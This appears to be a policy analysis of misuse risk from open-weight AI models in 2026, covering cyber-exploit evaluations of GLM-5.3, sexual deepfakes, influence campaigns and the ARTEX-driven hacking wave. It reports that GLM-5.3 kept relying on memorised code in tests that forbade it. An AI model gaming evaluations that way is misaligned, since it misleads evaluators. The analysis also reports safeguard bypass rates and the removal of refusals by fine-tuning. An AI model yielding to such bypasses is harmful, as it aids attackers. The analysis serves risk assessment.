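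An attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a program or technique that uses the flaw to do something, such as take over a computer. Z.ai's own figures suggest that GLM-5.3 was closer to the best closed models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench as a test that gives the model a flaw and checks whether it can build a complete exploit. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for the closed Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

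Open models progressed quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that another open Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. NIST published its assessment of Kimi K3 in July, only three weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The researchers found that GLM-5.3, which anyone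 could download, also has strong capabilities for building complete exploits without human help.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but added that defenders could benefit too.

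Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers and governments see open ones as dangerous. It also chose the attacks and ran them on its own product, and attackers who had spent months on Claude might have done better. But its view of GLM-5.3's abilities has independent support. Twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model.

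The exact failure rate matters less than it seems when people can download the weights. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Someone who runs a copy on their own computer can leave out the screening and monitoring. The trained refusals come with the weights, but OpenAI showed with gpt-oss that further training can remove nearly all of them. For a capable attacker, the failure rate would therefore be close to 100% even if Z.ai had trained the model much better.

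The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. It moved between machines in the simulated networks, wrote its own tools and repaired them when they failed. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open model, although closed models had begun to show similar abilities with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

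In some tests of this kind, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model often recalled the original code from its training and could compare it with the altered version. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and GLM-5.3 kept using recalled code in separate tests that explicitly forbade it. A high score may therefore overstate how well a model would find flaws in code it has never seen. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so it probably distorts comparisons between open and closed models less than it distorts the scores themselves.

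### How far open models trail closed ones

Several organisations have measured the gap in months by finding the earlier closed models that performed about as well as a given open one and counting the time between the releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so in July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

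AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience in security. It also used simulated networks, including one where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on the networks than on the short tasks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also could not tell whether the model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

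CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 in July (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated GLM-5.3's lag in cyber ability, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI also tracks the gap in general ability.

| Measured by | Open model | Measure | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
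| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tests | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | Index of general ability | 4 months on average |

These estimates agree that the lag is several months, but on little else. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models in cyber than in general ability, while Epoch's two figures suggest the opposite for recent open models. Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3 is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's comparison, because six or seven months before GLM-5.3's August release was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. One likely reason is that Anthropic compared the ability to build exploits, while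 Epoch's index covers cyber ability more broadly.

AISI also found that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help defenders with small budgets, but they also let attackers make many more attempts.

### What the tests change

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2023 that the evidence of added biological risk was weak. Trials with people mostly support this for the models they tested, and the gpt-oss study found at most a small increase. But that study used open models from 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, so the tests of GLM-5.3 don't show whether the open models of 2026 would help someone make a biological weapon.

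Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgment that the marginal risk in cybersecurity was low has held up much less well. By September 2026 the open model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, a closed model that was available only to selected defenders. An attacker without access to Mythos Preview could download GLM-5.3 instead, which is a marginal risk by Kapoor and colleagues' own method. However, the tests measured only what GLM-5.3 can do and how weak its safeguards are, not how much harm anyone has done with it.

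The likely harm depends largely on the defenders. The measured lag between closed and open models supports the 2024 assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, because those who can use the best closed models have them several months before attackers can download something similar. Open models also help defenders. Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek, and argued that small security teams should have such tools too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in.

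None of these tests shows whether defenders will use the time. The Next Web also quotes a critic who thinks the defensive case is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. A six-month lead would not protect a hospital that takes a year to install a fix.

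## What recorded misuse shows

Sexual imagery is the best-documented harm from open models, and the one Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in 2023. For most other misuse types, the public record either concerns closed models or does not identify the model. The evidence on hacking falls in between, because investigators named some of the models behind a series of attacks in October 2026.

### Sexual images of adults and children

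In 2023, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff studied online forums where people share child sexual abuse material. According to Kapoor and colleagues' summary, less than 1% of the material was photorealistic and computer-generated, and most of that came from the open image generator Stable Diffusion. The added harm was therefore small compared with what already existed.

But the share of files is a poor measure of the harm. Offenders can train a model on pictures of a child who has already suffered abuse and use it to make new pictures of that child. People caught with real images can claim that a computer generated them. Moderators and police have to sort through lifelike fakes to find children who are in danger now. Watermarks could help with this, but users of Stable Diffusion had disabled them.

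Lakatos (2023) studied websites that turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual ones. The sites had tens of millions of visitors, who needed no machine-learning skills, and Lakatos found that open models were driving the sites' growth. Lakatos did not compare open models with closed models or Photoshop, so Kapoor and colleagues gave the study only partial credit for evidence of marginal risk.

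The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. These figures are good evidence that the harm is growing, but not of how much of the growth is due to open release. The charity's total does not separate open models from closed ones, and video generators also improved a lot in that time.

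### Why the added risk came out as considerable

The 2024 paper's second worked example is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The threat is that someone digitally alters a picture of a real person to make it sexual. The perpetrators are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and their victims include public figures and people they know.

The existing risk was serious. People had long used Photoshop, and later face-swapping software, to make non-consensual sexual images. In 2020, researchers reported that a Telegram bot built on such older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Existing defences were weak because the software ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely. Social media platforms could remove images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinated the removal of known ones, but this does little about newly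 generated images.

To assess marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues compared open image generators with Photoshop and closed image generators. Photoshop takes skill, whereas anyone can use an open model once somebody has fine-tuned it to depict a particular person. Closed generators had safeguards against such requests, while users of open ones could easily remove theirs. The paper also cited several incidents with identifiable victims.

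The authors also thought it generally infeasible to stop the models spreading, because many could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. They considered it feasible and warranted to crack down on models tailored to making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and on the distribution of that imagery. They assumed that people would go on misusing the models already released, even if later ones had robust safeguards, and that some would move to encrypted services or the dark web.

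The paper rated the added risk of models that find software flaws as low, and defenders can use those models too. But access to the image generator used to make a fake doesn't help the person whose face appears in it.

### Do closed models' safeguards work better?

In 2023 the answer seemed to be yes, and this was an important part of the case that open image models were distinctly risky. Around the new year of 2026, X users began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok's image generator is closed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and the group did not determine how many of the people shown had consented, so the number of images that would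 count as NCII is lower, though still very large.

Keeping a model closed lets its developer install effective safeguards but doesn't guarantee that the developer will. Grok could also post its images directly to a social network owned by the same company, so the usual distinction between model and platform barely existed.

xAI did have one option that the developer of an open model lacks. After an outcry in January it limited image generation on X to paying users, and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It could change the service for everyone at once. Stability AI had put filters in Stable Diffusion in 2022, and users got around them easily because they had the weights. The authors' claim therefore needs a condition: closed models are safer for this kind of imagery if their developers want them to be, or if somebody makes them.

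### CivitAI and the ban on nudification apps

Kapoor and Narayanan gave CivitAI as their example of a downstream choke point. In May 2025 the site banned models that depict real people, under pressure from the companies that processed its card payments. This supports their case for acting downstream, since a few firms got the site to change its policy without anyone restricting Stable Diffusion.

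But in July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Pressure on one site mostly makes such models harder to find, which still helps when many of the people looking for them have little skill or patience. To do more, the same pressure would have to reach every large host.

The European Union now bans nudification apps. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the ban applies from 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated CSAM. This is close to what the 2023 post recommended, because it targets a product built with a model and leaves general-purpose weights available. The ban is too new to know whether it works. It should be most useful against commercial services that advertise and take payments, and least useful against a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

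### Influence campaigns and fraud

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, partly because it worried that people would use the model to produce propaganda in bulk. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during that time.

By October 2026 OpenAI had plenty of evidence of misuse, but it concerned its own closed service. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) describes two campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about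 a dozen outlets. They also used AI to write social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention.

The comments fit Kapoor and Narayanan's view that spreading disinformation is harder than writing it. Kapoor and colleagues had criticised earlier research for measuring how cheaply a model could write propaganda while ignoring the cost of distributing it, such as maintaining fake accounts. The more successful parts of these campaigns relied on older methods, including a front organisation and access to real publications. The operators could probably have faked documents without ChatGPT, or with an open model after OpenAI banned them. The case therefore gives little reason to single out open models, although it shows that the developer of a closed model can detect and interrupt some campaigns.

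Evidence on phishing and voice cloning is thinner still, and does not separate open models from closed ones. Victims usually cannot tell what produced a fake email or phone call. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argued in July that AI had been good at such deception for several years without transforming how attackers work. If that is right, the added risk from any model, open or closed, has been modest so far.

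### The hacking wave of October 2026

So many serious software flaws and break-ins came to light in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". Arghire (2026) reports in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* that hackers attacked the Alpine Linux project through a flaw of the highest severity in GitLab, a system for storing and managing code. The most prominent case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on somebody else's server.

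Defenders using closed models discovered PHP2Shell. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, writes that the security companies Calif and Wiz each found the flaws with the help of a leading model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A 2024 security audit had already found one of the flaws, but PHP's maintainers did not fix it, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

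News of the PHP2Shell flaws leaked before the fix was ready, and attackers were already exploiting them when the fix came out. Silcock, a programmer who says he isn't a security expert, thinks that publishing any fix now invites an attack, because attackers can use a model to quickly find the flaw from the changed code and build an exploit. An open model that was good enough at building exploits could be used this way too, which would make it dangerous even when a closed model had found the flaw first. But Silcock does not identify which models, if any, the PHP2Shell attackers used.

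More is known about the attacks carried out with ARTEX. A Chinese security engineer released the program earlier in the year for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, explains that ARTEX directs a team of AI agents and works with any model. The program is open-source, but the model it uses may be closed. On 8 October, after the attacks, its developer announced an end to public releases. People who already had copies could keep using them, as with downloaded model weights.

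Investigators have described three ARTEX campaigns in some detail:

- **South Korean banks.** Between late September and early October a hacker broke into several financial institutions and stole data. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the American security company CrowdStrike found that the hacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, along with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6.
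- **ConnectWise.** Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-aligned group, Storm-0940, for attacks on the customers of this IT management company and on many other organisations. In several cases the group gained privileged access within three hours of starting on a target, although most of its attempts failed. Greig does not name the model.
- **Vapor Panda.** Starting on 17 October, this Chinese state-backed group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence and nuclear companies. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM".

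The damage done by Vapor Panda is uncertain. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, counts about 140 compromised targets in 11 days, including intrusions in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike had confirmed activity after the initial break-in at nine targets.

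Some of these attacks would surely have happened anyway. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, and a CrowdStrike executive told Kapko that only the attacks' speed and scale were new. But the scale matters, because a group limited to human speed would have had to attack many of those 200 organisations later or not at all. A human hacker typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

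It is much harder to say whether open weights made the difference. GLM-5.3 is open and DeepSeek generally publishes its weights, but Grok 4.6 is a commercial service. The hacker who attacked the banks probably didn't run DeepSeek privately. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the hacker "likely accessed DeepSeek" through a reseller. If the reseller ran its own copy, open weights helped hide the hacker's activity from DeepSeek. If it passed requests on to DeepSeek, the hacker could have done the same with a closed model.

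### Was open release tolerable after all?

In early October Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. The weights of GLM-5.3, a model of similar capability, had by then been public for more than a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new level of danger.

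Others had predicted much worse. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos", because Mythos could give attackers unknown flaws in nearly all software.

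On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, though he was nervous about it. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software, and he gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability. He stayed fairly calm mainly because an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit.

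Lambert is right that public infrastructure did not collapse in October. But GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3's weights came out more than four months later, and in the meantime selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before defenders had done most of that work. A quiet September is therefore better evidence for giving defenders a head start than for releasing the weights immediately.

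Saxe, a security researcher, argues more broadly for wide access because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe adds that defenders have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team can already break into any organisation without it. Saxe therefore wants the best closed models to be widely available, with monitoring, and American companies to release stronger open models so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones.

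Part of this argument weighs against open release. Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models because dedicated teams would watch for attackers and block them, and says that attackers can make open models more useful by removing their safeguards and training them further. Saxe accepts this added risk of open models as the lesser danger. Saxe also wrote in July that the pattern of attacks had not changed suddenly. Kapko reports that CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. One company's count over two months is weak evidence of a trend, but Saxe's July statement is now out of date.

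### Which misuse gets counted

A closed developer can search its records for misuse, ban the accounts and publish what it found, as OpenAI did with the Russian and Iranian campaigns. A person who runs an open model on their own computer leaves the developer no record. If investigators identified 30 of 100 campaigns that used closed models but only five of 100 that used open ones, closed models would appear to be misused six times as often. Public cases therefore can't show which kind of model people misuse more.

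Investigators sometimes learn by luck which models an attacker used. CrowdStrike could name the models used against the South Korean banks because the hacker had left the session records in folders that anyone on the internet could open. If the hacker had been more careful, investigators would have had only the damage to study. Closed developers' published reports are also incomplete, because a company can report only the misuse it detects and may choose not to publish everything.

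There are hardly any recorded cases of misuse involving biological weapons. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, October 2026) still treated a major terrorist attack with AI as something that had yet to happen. Because biological attacks are so difficult, attempts are unlikely to be frequent, and a few years without an attack are compatible with a risk large enough to worry about.

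Better records are possible for some uses of open models, because many people rent access to them from hosting companies. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these companies know which models they are running, so developers could work with them on monitoring. A reseller like the one in the South Korean case might then notice an attack in progress, if it chose to monitor for one. This would not cover models running on private hardware.
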